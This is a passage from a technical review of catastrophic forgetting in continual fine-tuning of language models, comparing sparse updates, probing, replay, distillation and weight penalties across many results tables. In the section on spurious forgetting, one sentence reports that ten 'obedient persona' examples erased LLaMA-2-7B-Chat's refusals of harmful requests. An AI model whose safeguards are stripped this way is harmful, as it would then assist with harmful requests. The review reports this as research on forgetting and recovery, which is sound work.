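With T5-large, OLieRA averaged 79.6% on four tasks and 72.6% on fifteen, 0.8 and 0.2 points above N-LoRA's published scores. With LLaMA-7B it averaged 77.7%, 0.1 points above N-LoRA's published score. Replacing the scaling with ordinary additive updates lowered the four-task average to 77.2%, so the scaling accounts for most of the gain over O-LoRA's 75.8%.

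The orthogonality penalty in OLieRA encourages smaller weights rather than keeping the tasks apart. It multiplies exp(ΔWᵢ) by the transpose of exp(ΔWⱼ) and penalises the size of the result. Because exponentials are always positive, every entry of this product is a sum of positive numbers and can never be zero, however different the two updates are.

### Training weights chosen at random

*LiT* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained only about 0.03% of a model's weights, selected at random before seeing any data. Random selection should work badly if reducing forgetting depends on finding the right weights for each task. *LiT* used the same selection for all eight TRACE tasks, so each task could change the weights trained on earlier ones. For comparison, it also trained a single rank-1 LoRA pair through all the tasks, with the same number of trained values.

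| Model | LoRA: final score | Backward transfer | Random weights: final score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.76 | −5.82 | 62.15 | −1.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.49 | −10.83 | 65.97 | −1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.40 | −20.32 | 67.35 | −1.80 |

Random weights led to far less forgetting on every model. On Qwen3.5-9B, final accuracy on FOMC, a task that involves classifying statements about monetary policy, was 66.9% with random weights and 0.8% with LoRA.

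Using separate positions for each task did not improve accuracy. Lei and colleagues also trained each task independently from the original model, with its own random selection of weights, and then added all eight updates together. On Qwen3-8B, two such selections of 2.7 million weights each would share only about a thousand. The merged model scored 63.1%, compared with 66.0% for training in sequence on shared positions, and the ranking was the same for the other two models. The two methods differ in more than their positions, because tasks trained in sequence can adjust to earlier updates and independently trained tasks can't. Still, the result gives no sign that collisions limited accuracy.

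Differences in update size don't explain the advantage of random weights over LoRA either. On Qwen3-8B, the total change had an L2 norm of 139 with random weights and 146 with LoRA. Lei and colleagues also measured how much an update for one task disturbs the layer outputs on texts from another. With both kinds of update rescaled to the same size, the average disturbance was 1.2% for random weights and 4.9% for LoRA, and it was lower for random weights in all 56 pairs of tasks.

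The shape of the updates is a more likely explanation. A rank-1 update makes all its change in a single direction, so it fully affects any text with features in that direction. The random updates spread the same amount of change over hundreds of directions, and their strongest effect in any one direction was about a sixteenth as large. This conflicts with Yang and colleagues' suggestion that confining each task to very few dimensions reduces forgetting.

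The shape of the update is not the whole explanation, however. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B changed the weights less than half as much in total as the random updates did, and its strongest effect in any direction was about the same. The fully fine-tuned model still scored lower on the eight tasks, at 63.65%, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 43.8% to 11.8%. The model with random updates scored 38.1% on that test.

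Lei and colleagues used one random seed and did not test an L1 penalty or weights chosen for their importance. Sparse training limited forgetting even with randomly chosen weights, though a careful choice might do better.

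## Whether old tasks are lost or misread by the output layer, 2023 to 2026

After training on the tasks in sequence with a single low-rank pair, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.8% on FOMC. Guessing among the three FOMC labels would score 33%, so the model was probably answering with labels from other tasks. Several studies since 2023 argue that much measured forgetting is of this kind, and that the backbone still computes features that separate the old labels but the output layer maps them to newer labels.

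### Head bias in a four-label example

When a classifier has one head for the labels of all tasks, the slope of the loss with respect to a label's score is p − y for each training text, where p is the probability the model gives that label and y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. An old label is never correct while the model trains on a new task, so every training text pushes the old label's score down and the new labels' average score up.

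Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023), in *Learn or Recall?*, found that a language model's features all point in roughly similar directions, whatever the text. Much of what the head learns from new texts therefore also affects how it classifies old ones. If old and new texts had unrelated features, training the head on new texts would do little harm to old tasks.

In a simple example, a backbone has three features. The first is 1 for every text. The second is 1 for sports reports, −1 for business reports and 0 for reviews. The third is 1 for positive reviews, −1 for negative ones and 0 for news. After training on news, the head's weights are (0, 2, 0) for "sport" and (0, −2, 0) for "business". The weights for "positive" and "negative" start at zero. The backbone is then frozen, and the head is trained in small steps on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews until it gives the right label a probability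 of 99.3%. The weights end at (−1.5, 2, 0) for "sport", (−1.5, −2, 0) for "business", (1.5, 0, 3) for "positive" and (1.5, 0, −3) for "negative".

| Text | Stage | Score for sport | Business | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports report | Before reviews | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sports report | After reviews | 0.5 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Positive review | Before reviews | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
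| Positive review | After reviews | −1.5 | −1.5 | 4.5 | −1.5 |

Accuracy on news has fallen from 100% to zero, although the features have not changed. "Sport" still scores 4 more than "business" on a sports report, so the model would still label the report correctly if it chose only among the news labels. Head bias therefore matters most in class-incremental tests, where the model must choose among the labels from every task so far.

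Freezing the old labels' weights delays the error but doesn't prevent it, because the new labels can still gain weight on the feature that all texts share. By the time the model again assigns 99.3% probability to the correct labels for the reviews, both new labels score about 2.3 on a sports report, while "sport" still scores only 2.

### Models that write their labels as words

A model that generates its answer as text also has an output layer, with one row of weights per vocabulary token, and the same bias can arise there. It can also arise in the backbone. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, showed this with small transformers that learned facts about invented people. They split the possible answers, such as home towns, into two halves, and gave one group of people answers from the first half and another group answers from the second. The model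 learned both groups together, then trained on new people whose answers all came from the second half.

Recall of the first group collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, without any first-group facts in the training data, and later declined slowly. During the collapse, the features for all the old facts moved in a common direction, which raised the scores of second-half answers. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The collapse therefore came from a shared shift that hid the old facts, and the slow decline came from the gradual loss of individual facts.

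The recovery depends on a normalisation layer, which keeps each feature vector at a fixed length. A large shared shift therefore makes the part that identifies a particular fact smaller. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, the shift interferes with them too, so training shrinks it.

In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with about a billion weights, old facts came back when the new facts concerned invented people with random answers, but not when the new facts were about real products and their makers. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's name hints at its maker, so the shared shift stays useful and training never removes it. Deleting the strongest single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases, while deleting a random direction of the same size had no effect. The experiments did not include classification, but it looks more like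 the second case because a text does predict its label, so the shift would probably persist there.

Wrong-task labels almost certainly explain accuracies below chance, such as T5-large's 7.4% on the 15-task test. Lost knowledge alone would lower accuracy only to the level of guessing, about 37%, so wrong-task labels account for the further 30-point drop. The separate models score 41 points above guessing, and T5-large may have lost the knowledge needed to match them or may still have it but not show it in its answers.

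### Probing BERT after five datasets

A probe is a new classifier, usually a single linear layer, trained on the features of a frozen backbone. In *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023) trained BERT on the five standard text-classification datasets in four different orders, then froze it and trained a probe for each dataset. The probes averaged between 75.2% and 76.8%, depending on the order, compared with 78.9% for a jointly trained model. In de Masson d'Autume and colleagues' experiments on the same datasets, BERT's own output layer averaged 18.4%.

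The gap between 18.4% and 76% slightly overstates how much of the drop in accuracy is due to the head, because each probe chose only among its own dataset's labels, while the original head chose among all 33.

Tao and colleagues separate two kinds of forgetting. In intra-task forgetting, the labels within one task become hard to tell apart, and in inter-task forgetting, texts from different tasks get similar features. They found little intra-task forgetting and a lot of inter-task forgetting. When BERT trained on AG News and then on 30,000 Amazon reviews, the features of news items rotated into the region that the reviews occupied. News items that had been close together mostly stayed close. The correlation between an item's position within its topic and that of its former neighbours was between 0.72 and 0.84 for three of the four topics but about 0.5 for the fourth, so the rotation disrupted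 some of the arrangement within topics.

They also found that when BERT briefly replayed some old news items, the head's weights hardly changed direction, while the features of the news items moved back towards the head's weights for news. In the four-label example only the head moved, but here most of the correction came from the backbone. "Head bias" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because the fault is a mismatch between features and head that a change in either can cause or repair.

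### Freezing the backbone, the head or both

Zheng and colleagues trained Pythia-410M, a small text-generating model, on CLINC150, a set of 150 user intents split into 15 tasks. The accuracy of the model's own outputs fell from about 98% to 10%, while the accuracy of a linear probe for all 150 intents stayed almost level from the second task on.

They also found that the angle between each old label's weights in the head and the typical features of each label had changed. The new labels' weight vectors had not grown longer than the old ones. The angles changed more when the backbone was frozen, presumably because all the learning then had to happen in the head.

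Their experiments with freezing test the explanation more directly. The table shows final accuracy on CLINC150, Topic3 (25 topics from AG News, DBpedia and Yahoo) and FewRel (80 kinds of relation between two things named in a sentence). A cosine head scores labels by angle only, so the length of a label's weight vector doesn't affect its score. The warm-up is a short period of full fine-tuning on the first task.

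| Head | Frozen | Topic3 (%) | CLINC150 (%) | FewRel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Nothing | 19.7 | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| Cosine | Nothing | 16.9 | 6.0 | 11.4 |
| Cosine | Backbone | 17.1 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| Cosine | Old labels' weights | 51.0 | 64.3 | 33.5 |
| Cosine | Both | 53.2 | 62.7 | 33.6 |
| Linear | Both, after warm-up | 33.4 | 19.1 | 13.7 |
| Cosine | Both, after warm-up | 50.8 | 76.0 | 46.1 |

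Freezing the backbone alone did not improve accuracy on CLINC150. A model that classified the last of its 15 tasks perfectly and got everything else wrong would score 6.7%. Freezing only the old labels' weights raised accuracy to 64.3%, even though the backbone could still change. The linear head did badly even when the backbone and the old labels' weights were both frozen, because the new labels' weights could still grow, as in the four-label example.

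The best version also created outputs for all future labels at the start and trained them as wrong answers during the first task. It reached 70.6%, 84.5% and 62.0%, but it requires knowing the number of labels in advance. On Topic3, a method that replays generated examples scored higher, at 74.5%. Zheng and colleagues point to overlapping labels in that dataset, such as "Sci/Tech" in one task and "Computers & Internet" in another, which a frozen backbone can't learn to distinguish.

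### Knowledge that comes back after retraining

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* uses a stricter test than a probe. A model was trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then learned to answer questions about them (task 0), and then learned about 20,000 new people (task 1). Accuracy on task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

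To test whether the facts were lost, the experimenters retrained the model on half of the task 0 questions and tested it on the other half, whose answers the retraining couldn't supply. Accuracy on the second half recovered to nearly 100% when retraining began after those 150 steps, and to 96% when it began at the end of task 1. Sequential training had therefore destroyed only a few per cent of the facts. The model had instead lost the ability to produce them in reply to a question, which the paper calls task alignment.

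The same thing happened to safety training in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Training it on ten examples of an obedient persona cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to zero. Training it on ten examples of refusals then restored the rate to about 99%.

The paper attributes the forgetting to changes low in the network rather than in the output layer. The first 150 training steps of task 1 mostly reversed the weight changes from task 0, and later steps moved the lowest layers in new directions. Freezing the input embeddings and the lowest layers raised final accuracy on task 0 from 11.2% to 44.2%, with almost no loss on task 1. Replaying a stored fifth of the old data gave 76.9%, so freezing prevented only part of the forgetting.

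### Three measures of the same models

Kim and colleagues compared three ways of measuring forgetting in the same models. They used Topic3, CLINC150 and FewRel, plus Banking77 (77 kinds of question from bank customers) and TACRED (40 kinds of relation), and split each dataset by label into 5 to 15 tasks. Their main experiments covered four encoders (the base and large sizes of BERT and RoBERTa) and six text-generating models from the Pythia and Qwen families, with 70 million to 600 million weights. Some other tests used larger models, up to about eight billion weights. They trained the models with plain sequential fine-tuning and with several forms of replay and distillation.

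The first measure was the accuracy of the head trained through the whole sequence. For plain sequential fine-tuning of the generative models, backward transfer on this measure averaged −86.7 points. The second measure was the accuracy of a newly trained linear probe, for which backward transfer was close to zero for most models and methods.

The third measure used no trained classifier. The main version grouped the features into as many clusters as there were labels, matched clusters to labels as well as possible, and counted the texts that landed in the right cluster. A simpler version averaged the features of each label over half of the test texts and assigned each text in the other half to the nearest average. Both versions usually showed more forgetting than the probe and far less than the head. The table gives results for plain sequential fine-tuning. The middle column is the rise in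 nearest-average accuracy on a task when the model trained on it, and the last column is the change in that accuracy afterwards.

| Model and dataset | Trained head: later change | Nearest average: gain from training | Nearest average: later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Banking77 | −82.4 | 6.7 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CLINC150 | −55.4 | 2.8 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, FewRel | −68.4 | 9.4 | −2.9 |
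| Llama-3.2-1B, TACRED | −72.1 | 3.6 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Banking77 | −84.9 | 7.4 | −1.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, CLINC150 | −57.5 | 5.3 | −2.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, TACRED | −85.2 | 11.2 | −15.9 |

The losses in the last column are small, but considerable relative to what fine-tuning had added. Pretrained features already separated most of these labels, and training on a task improved the features by only a few points. Later tasks then removed between a quarter and just over half of that improvement, except on TACRED, where the loss exceeded the gain.

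Models whose features gained more from new tasks also tended to lose more on old ones. The correlation between the two measures averaged −0.74 across 150 combinations of model, clustering method and score, and was always negative. Kim and colleagues caution that some of this correlation comes from how the measures are defined, because both include the accuracy just after training on the task, with opposite signs.

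When Kim and colleagues gave the encoders a separate head for each task and specified which task each text came from, forgetting at the trained head almost vanished. Razdaibiedina and colleagues' BERT also had separate heads on the 15-task test, but it still lost about four fifths of its margin over guessing. Later training doesn't change the old heads in such a test, so that loss must have come from changes in the backbone. The results may differ because most of Kim and colleagues' sequences split a single dataset into groups of labels, so the kind of text hardly changes, while the 15-task test switches between reviews, news and logical inference.

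### Retraining only the output layer

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues froze the trained backbones of Pythia-410M, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B and retrained the output layer on each task's training data just before testing that task. These are the averages over the three models for plain sequential fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Tasks | Original head (%) | Retrained head (%) | Joint training (%) |
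|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 8 | 11.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Banking77 | 7 | 10.6 | 76.6 | 95.1 |
| CLINC150 | 15 | 5.7 | 74.9 | 96.8 |
| FewRel | 8 | 7.2 | 51.7 | 95.6 |
| Topic3 | 5 | 20.0 | 72.1 | 95.8 |

Across all five, retraining the head closed 74.6% of the gap between sequential and joint training. For three methods that combine generated replay with distillation, it closed between 96% and 99%. The best of them rose from 40.7% to 95.6%, against 96.4% for joint training. Before retraining, the backbones of these methods had kept most of the information needed to classify old texts, but their heads still misclassified most of those texts.

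Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining quarter after plain fine-tuning to damaged features, concentrated in FewRel, but this may overestimate the damage. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, a probe on sequentially trained Pythia-410M reached 77.4% on FewRel when choosing among all 80 relations. The retrained output layer of the same model reached only 51.3%, although it was trained on just the ten relations of the task being tested. The retraining used only the first token of each label, but the test required the whole label to be correct. Some of the 44 missing points may therefore be labels that began correctly and ended wrongly. The replay methods did not have this problem because their models had kept producing the old labels throughout training.

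In another respect the recovery figures are too optimistic, because a head retrained on one task does not have to identify which task a text belongs to, whereas the joint model does. A second version of the experiment avoids this by retraining the head once for all the tasks seen so far, on about one stored example per label. Over four combinations of dataset and method, the average for Llama-3.2-1B rose from 35.9% to 59.7%, about two fifths of the way to joint training. The result probably understates what the features contain, because the head was retrained on so few examples. The starting scores also varied a great deal. With plain sequential fine-tuning on CLINC150, the same model scored 5.9% in the main experiment and 47.6% in this one.

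### What a good probe score can hide

A probe needs labelled data from the old task, often all of it. Tao and colleagues trained each of their probes on 115,000 examples. If a publisher's news classifier has started labelling everything as a review, the publisher can't use a probe to repair it without the old news data, and if it had kept that data, it could have used replay instead.

A high probe score also doesn't show that the model retained anything from the sequence. On CLINC150, Zheng and colleagues' probe scored 91.05% before Pythia-410M had trained on any of the tasks and 91.08% afterwards, so pretraining alone was enough to produce the score. Even models that started from random weights reached high probe scores on intents by the end of the sequence, so the test was too easy to reveal much damage. FewRel is more informative, because the probe score rose from 52.2% before the sequence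 to 77.4% after it. The backbone had therefore learned something useful and kept at least part of it. The score with generated replay was about four points higher, at 81.5%, so under plain sequential training the model had either forgotten some of what it learned or learned less to begin with.

Some forgetting is certainly a loss of information. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a model of six million weights mainly on English, then fine-tuned it on Spanish while penalising changes in its outputs on text it had generated. When pretraining had used 20 tokens per weight, the model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. When pretraining had used 17,000, every gain in Spanish came with some loss of English, because the model had almost no spare capacity. Developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight. Still,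 learning a few dozen labels takes far less capacity than learning a language, so this limit probably matters less for short classification sequences.

### Why a penalty on the backbone may not help

Freezing the backbone is the extreme case of a penalty on its weights. On CLINC150, a model with a frozen backbone scored 6.1%, compared with 6.0% for one with no restriction, because the output layer was still trained only on new labels. There is little reason to expect a weaker L1, L2 or EWC penalty on the same weights to do better with that output layer.

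A penalty that also covers the output layer can hold the old labels' weights in place, which helped a lot in Zheng and colleagues' table. It can't hold the new labels' weights in place, because they have to grow for the model to learn the new task. Even with the old labels' weights fixed, a linear output layer misclassified most old texts. Limiting the new labels' advantage requires a change to the output layer itself, such as scoring labels by angle.

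Penalties are more likely to help in models that generate their labels as text, where part of the bias lies in the backbone. But in the one direct test, reported in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, EWC at its best strength raised accuracy on task 0 only from 11.2% to 13.5%. Nearly all the facts had survived plain sequential training, but EWC failed to preserve access to them. It also didn't assign especially high importance to the lowest layers, where freezing helped most.

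Most published tests of penalties don't show whether a penalty reduces the loss of old tasks or their misreading by the output layer. Huang and colleagues' L1 penalty prevented most of Llama3-8B's loss of general ability after training on RTE, but it may have preserved knowledge or only kept the model from answering exam questions with RTE's labels. The T5 results for N-LoRA are ambiguous in the same way. LoRA normally leaves the output layer frozen, so that layer's weights can't have drifted, but a large update elsewhere can still shift every answer towards the newest labels. An L1 penalty that shrinks the update would reduce this shift whether or not it protected the features used for old tasks.

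Michel's experiment with BERT comes closer, because each task had its own head and later training did not change the old heads. EWC's gain of nearly six points must therefore come from keeping the features compatible with those heads. The gain doesn't show that the features held more information, since newly trained probes might have scored equally well without EWC.

Kim and colleagues made the right measurements but did not use them to test a penalty on parameter change. Such a test would compare models trained with and without the penalty on three scores for each old task: accuracy when choosing among all labels, accuracy when choosing among the task's own labels, and the accuracy of a newly trained probe. If only the first score improved, the penalty would have reduced confusion between tasks. A better probe score would be evidence that the penalty had protected the features.

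## Penalties compared with replay, distillation and separate weights, 2023 to 2026

Replay puts old labels back into the training data, so it can repair an output layer that would otherwise train only on new labels, which a penalty on the backbone can't do. Other methods keep the model's outputs close to their earlier values (distillation), give each task its own weights, or average new weights with old ones. These methods differ in what they store, how much computation they need and whether they require the task's identity at test time.

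### What each method stores

Replay mixes examples of earlier tasks into the training data for a new one. The examples may be stored real texts or texts that the model generated before training on the new task. The loss then covers the old tasks again, so replay comes closest of these methods to joint training.

Distillation penalises changes in the model's outputs rather than in its weights. The training program keeps a frozen copy of the previous model, runs both models on the same texts and compares their answers. The best-known version, learning without forgetting, uses the new task's texts for this, so it needs no old data. Abrahamyan and Kumar write its loss as

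L = L_B + αT² KL(p_old ‖ p_new)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's label probabilities are from the old model's, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A temperature T above 1 evens out both sets of probabilities.

This penalty can block new learning if it covers the new labels as well as the old ones. Suppose the old model gives a new text's correct label a probability of 1% and one old label 90%. With T = 1, the loss is lowest when the correct label has a probability of (1 + 0.01α)/(1 + α) and the old label 0.9α/(1 + α). At α = 1 these are 50.5% and 45%, so the model labels the text correctly. At α = 3 they are 25.8% and 67.5%, so the model assigns the old label instead.

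Separate weights avoid forgetting altogether, because each task gets its own soft prompt, pair of low-rank matrices or mask over the network's units, which later training does not change. The difficulty is choosing the right set at test time. In *Taming the Beast* (2021), a study of dialogue models, the system chose automatically among small per-task modules and was right 98% of the time for intent recognition. These modules and replay did about equally well on intents, whereas forgetting was severe with both an L2 penalty and EWC.

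Checkpoint averaging replaces the model's weights with a weighted average of their current values and an earlier saved copy, either once at the end of a task or several times during it.

| Method | Kept from earlier tasks | Extra work in training | Needs the task at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 or L2 penalty | Anchor weights | A simple sum over the weights at each step | No |
| EWC | Anchor weights and importance scores | The same, plus gradients on old examples after each task | No |
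| Replay of stored examples | Old texts with their labels | Training on them | No |
| Replay of generated examples | The previous model, during training | Generating the texts and training on them | No |
| Distillation | The previous model, during training | Running the previous model on each batch | No |
| Separate weights | One set per task | Little or none | Yes, unless something infers it |
| Checkpoint averaging | An earlier copy of the weights | Occasional averaging | No |

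### The T5-large scores of 2023

In 2023, Wang and colleagues compared O-LoRA with EWC, learning without forgetting and replay on T5-large. The last row of the table gives their result for training a new pair of low-rank matrices on each task with no protection against forgetting.

| Method | Four tasks (%) | Fifteen tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 50.3 | 45.1 |
| Learning without forgetting | 52.3 | 46.9 |
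| Replay | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Fresh low-rank pairs, no penalty | 66.4 | 61.2 |

Replay beat EWC by 7.5 points on four tasks and 9.1 on fifteen, but the low-rank pairs trained without protection against forgetting beat both methods. EWC and replay trained the whole model, so the table doesn't separate the effect of each method from the effect of how many weights it trained. It doesn't show how replay or EWC would have performed on low-rank updates.

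The table also omits EWC's penalty strength and the number of examples in the replay store, so it is hard to judge whether the comparison was fair to these baselines. O-LoRA, which finished 15 to 18 points above replay, used penalty strengths chosen for individual tasks in the longer sequences. EWC's score on the four tasks varies between studies. Qin and Joty's earlier experiments, which used far less training data, gave 40.6%.

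Changing the size of the replay store can affect results by more than the gap between replay and EWC. *MSSR* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports two sets of results for what appears to be the same test, in which the store grew from 512 to 4,096 examples. Average retention rose from 62.1% to 80.3% in one set and from 68.7% to 76.8% in the other, with most of the gain reached by 2,048 examples in both.

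The paper's main experiment trained low-rank updates to models with 7 to 9 billion weights on eleven tasks, from AG News to competition mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 67.3% across the tasks without replay, 70.6% with replay at fixed intervals and 75.0% with the paper's own schedule. That schedule estimates how well the model retains each stored example, replays poorly retained examples more often and gradually lengthens the intervals. It took only 5% more time than fixed replay.

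On AG News, replay at fixed intervals raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 62.2% to 76.4%. It did not improve Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy went from 78.1% to 76.8%. The benefit of replay therefore depends on how much the model would have forgotten without it.

### Ten intent tasks and eight combinations

In a March 2026 study, Abrahamyan and Kumar tested replay, distillation and task masks in every combination. They divided CLINC150's 150 intents, with 100 training examples each, into ten tasks with no labels in common. They trained three small networks: a feed-forward network that averages the word features in a text, a recurrent network that reads the words in order, and a transformer encoder. None appears to have been pretrained.

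The replay method takes a trial training step on the new task, then adds to the batch the stored examples on which that step would worsen performance most. The masking method scales each hidden unit up or down for each task, and training changes a unit less if earlier tasks used it heavily.

The table gives average accuracy, followed in brackets by backward transfer averaged over the stages of the sequence. Both are in percentage points.

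| Method | Feed-forward | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 87.7 | 84.5 | 87.1 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 10.0 | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| Replay | 19.3 (−76.8) | 58.5 (−22.7) | 74.4 (−15.9) |
| Distillation | 0.7 (−34.2) | 18.9 (−55.7) | 52.5 (−13.3) |
| Masks | 41.3 (−49.9) | 9.4 (−95.7) | 13.0 (−90.6) |
| Replay and distillation | 2.5 (−14.9) | 73.2 (+0.1) | 75.3 (+2.1) |
| Replay and masks | 97.4 (0.0) | 87.6 (−4.1) | 87.3 (−5.3) |
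| Distillation and masks | 5.0 (−24.8) | 21.6 (−53.5) | 32.4 (−45.8) |
| All three | 84.8 (−0.7) | 90.6 (−3.5) | 87.1 (−2.3) |

Sequential fine-tuning scored about the same as a network that answered only the last task correctly. Adding replay raised accuracy in all twelve possible comparisons, by 1.8 to 79.7 points.

Distillation was much less dependable. Adding it always helped the recurrent network and always hurt the feed-forward one. With distillation alone, the feed-forward network scored no better than guessing among 150 intents. The penalty may have been too strong for that network, as in the example with α = 3. Abrahamyan and Kumar did not test how its strength affected the results.

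With masks alone, the recurrent network and the transformer performed about as well as with sequential fine-tuning, which is surprising because masks are meant to keep tasks separate. If all the tasks shared one output layer, training on new labels could still have lowered the scores of old ones, and replay would have corrected that. This would explain why masks and replay worked so much better together than either did alone.

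The study doesn't report the size of the replay store or repeat the runs with different random seeds, so small differences between the combinations mean little. It also didn't test any penalties on weights, such as L1, L2 or EWC. Learning without Forgetting is a form of regularisation, but it constrains outputs, so its failures here are not evidence against those penalties.

### Replay without stored data

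A language model can generate its own replay examples. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before each new task, sample text from the copy, and then penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the copy's predictions on that text and those of the model being trained. This combines replay with distillation, and because the text comes from the old model, the comparison covers the kind of text the model handled before.

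In a small demonstration, a model with two million weights learned to add, reverse and sort digits, and then to add modulo 1,000. Ordinary training on each new task destroyed its accuracy on the earlier ones, but generated replay prevented any forgetting.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Given only the marker that begins a document, the model produced text resembling its pretraining data, including a medical abstract and Python code. Training the model to match the old model's predictions on such text prevented nearly all of the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

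The training objective used on the replayed text also matters. When Marek and colleagues replaced the generated text with another model's public pretraining data, training the model to match its old predictions, which only requires it to stay the same, still limited forgetting. Ordinary next-token training on the same data caused more forgetting than no replay at all, possibly because the model had to learn an unfamiliar collection of text.

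Replay also saved training time in their experiments. A low learning rate reduces forgetting on its own, but halving it roughly doubles the number of steps needed to learn the new task. With replay, the model could train at a high learning rate and still forget little. By default, the replay batches were a quarter the size of the new-task batches. But most of these experiments used models with fewer than 50 million weights and a single new task, so they don't show how well generated replay limits forgetting over a long sequence of tasks.

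### A hundred tasks in a row

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*. They trained Qwen3-4B on 100 question-and-answer sets in turn and did not tell it at test time which set a question came from. One version used random strings of characters, another used facts about invented people and places, and the third used real questions that the model had failed to answer beforehand. The tests repeated the training questions, so they measured memory for individual facts rather than classification.

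In the table, "merged updates" means training a new pair of low-rank matrices for each task, then merging it into the model's weights. The other single methods trained one pair across all tasks. Online EWC and synaptic intelligence penalised changes to that pair's entries.

| Method | Random strings (%) | Invented facts (%) | Real questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
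| Online EWC | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| Distillation | 3.3 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Generated replay | 4.2 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Merged updates | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Replay and merged updates | 16.6 | 32.4 | 48.2 |
| The same with synaptic intelligence | 15.7 | 41.2 | 54.8 |
| The same with distillation too | 18.5 | 41.8 | 44.3 |

Neither online EWC nor synaptic intelligence helped much alone. An initial search over 90 combinations included online EWC, but the full comparison of combinations used synaptic intelligence, so EWC has a final score only when used alone.

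A penalty did better when added to other methods. Synaptic intelligence added 5.8 points on the invented facts and 6.3 on the real questions, averaged over all eight combinations of the other three methods, with a standard error of about one point. It produced no measurable gain on the random strings. Replay added 9.5 to 19.3 points, and merged updates added 5.9 to 20.5.

Zhang and colleagues recommend using all four methods together because that version ranked in the top three on every dataset. The version without distillation had a higher average (37.2% compared with 34.9%), but the difference is within the variation between runs, which was as much as 10 points for some combinations.

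Even the best combinations only slowed forgetting. With sequential fine-tuning, accuracy on a set of questions halved after one or two further tasks. With the best combination on each dataset, it halved after between 19 and 44. The small number of replayed texts may partly explain why forgetting continued. The model generated 300 texts before each task, and by the end these had to represent 99 earlier sets, with about three texts per set.

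A model could remember the tasks and still lose other abilities. The original model averaged 69.4% on four tests of mathematics and general knowledge. After training on the invented facts, a model that used replay, merged updates and synaptic intelligence averaged 13.0%. Replacing the merged updates with O-LoRA raised this average to 26.8% but improved memory for the facts by only one point.

That comparison used O-LoRA's released code, which differs from the published formula. According to Zhang and colleagues, the code compares the A matrices and penalises the absolute values of the dot products instead of their squares.

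### Averaging as an L2 penalty in steps

Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2026), in *Forget About It*, tested a method that stores no examples and adds nothing to the loss. At a few points during each task, the program replaces the current weights z with

(1 − β)z + βa

where a is the model from the start of the task. Training then continues from the average, and a last averaging step ends the task. The result of each averaging step is also the x that minimises

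½‖x − z‖² + β/(2(1 − β)) ‖x − a‖²

so averaging is a proximal step for an L2 penalty. In the two-weight model, task A ends at (1, 0) and unpenalised training on B at (0.5, −0.5). Averaging them equally gives (0.75, −0.25), exactly where an L2 penalty with μ = 2 ended. It has the same weakness too, since it pulls back the weights that B needs along with those that A needs.

Kleiman and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B on DBpedia, Amazon, Yahoo and AG News, in that order. The replay store held 500 examples and supplied about a tenth of the training text after the first task.

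| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 78.4 | 0.8 | 117.5 |
| Replay | 78.8 | 0.3 | 133.0 |
| Both | 79.8 | 0.2 | 130.7 |

Averaging came within half a point of replay, and combining them did slightly better than either alone. With low-rank updates to Qwen3-14B, averaging reached 79.9% and replay 78.6%. A replay-based method that also merges models adaptively was 2.7 points ahead of averaging at 1.7 billion weights, but one point behind at 14 billion.

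In another experiment, Kleiman and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics and then on legal classification. A stronger pull towards the mathematics model raised the final mathematics score from 69.9% to 73.0% but lowered legal accuracy from 91.2% to 88.1%. Averaging once at the end preserved the mathematics score about as well as repeated averaging of the same overall strength, but left legal accuracy two points lower.

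Just lowering the learning rate for the second task came close to these results. Any test of a penalty should therefore include a lower learning rate as a control, since it also limits how far the weights move and needs no stored copy of them.

### Sparse memory layers and learning from rewards

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) limit change by building a model in which each text uses few weights. They replaced one layer in a model of 1.3 billion weights with a memory of a million slots. For each token, the layer runs four separate searches and retrieves the 32 best-matching slots from each, so most of the memory is not used in any given answer.

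Training only the slots that a new text uses still caused forgetting, because some of them serve many kinds of text. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot by

(share of the new batch's lookups) × log[(N + 1)/(n + 1)]

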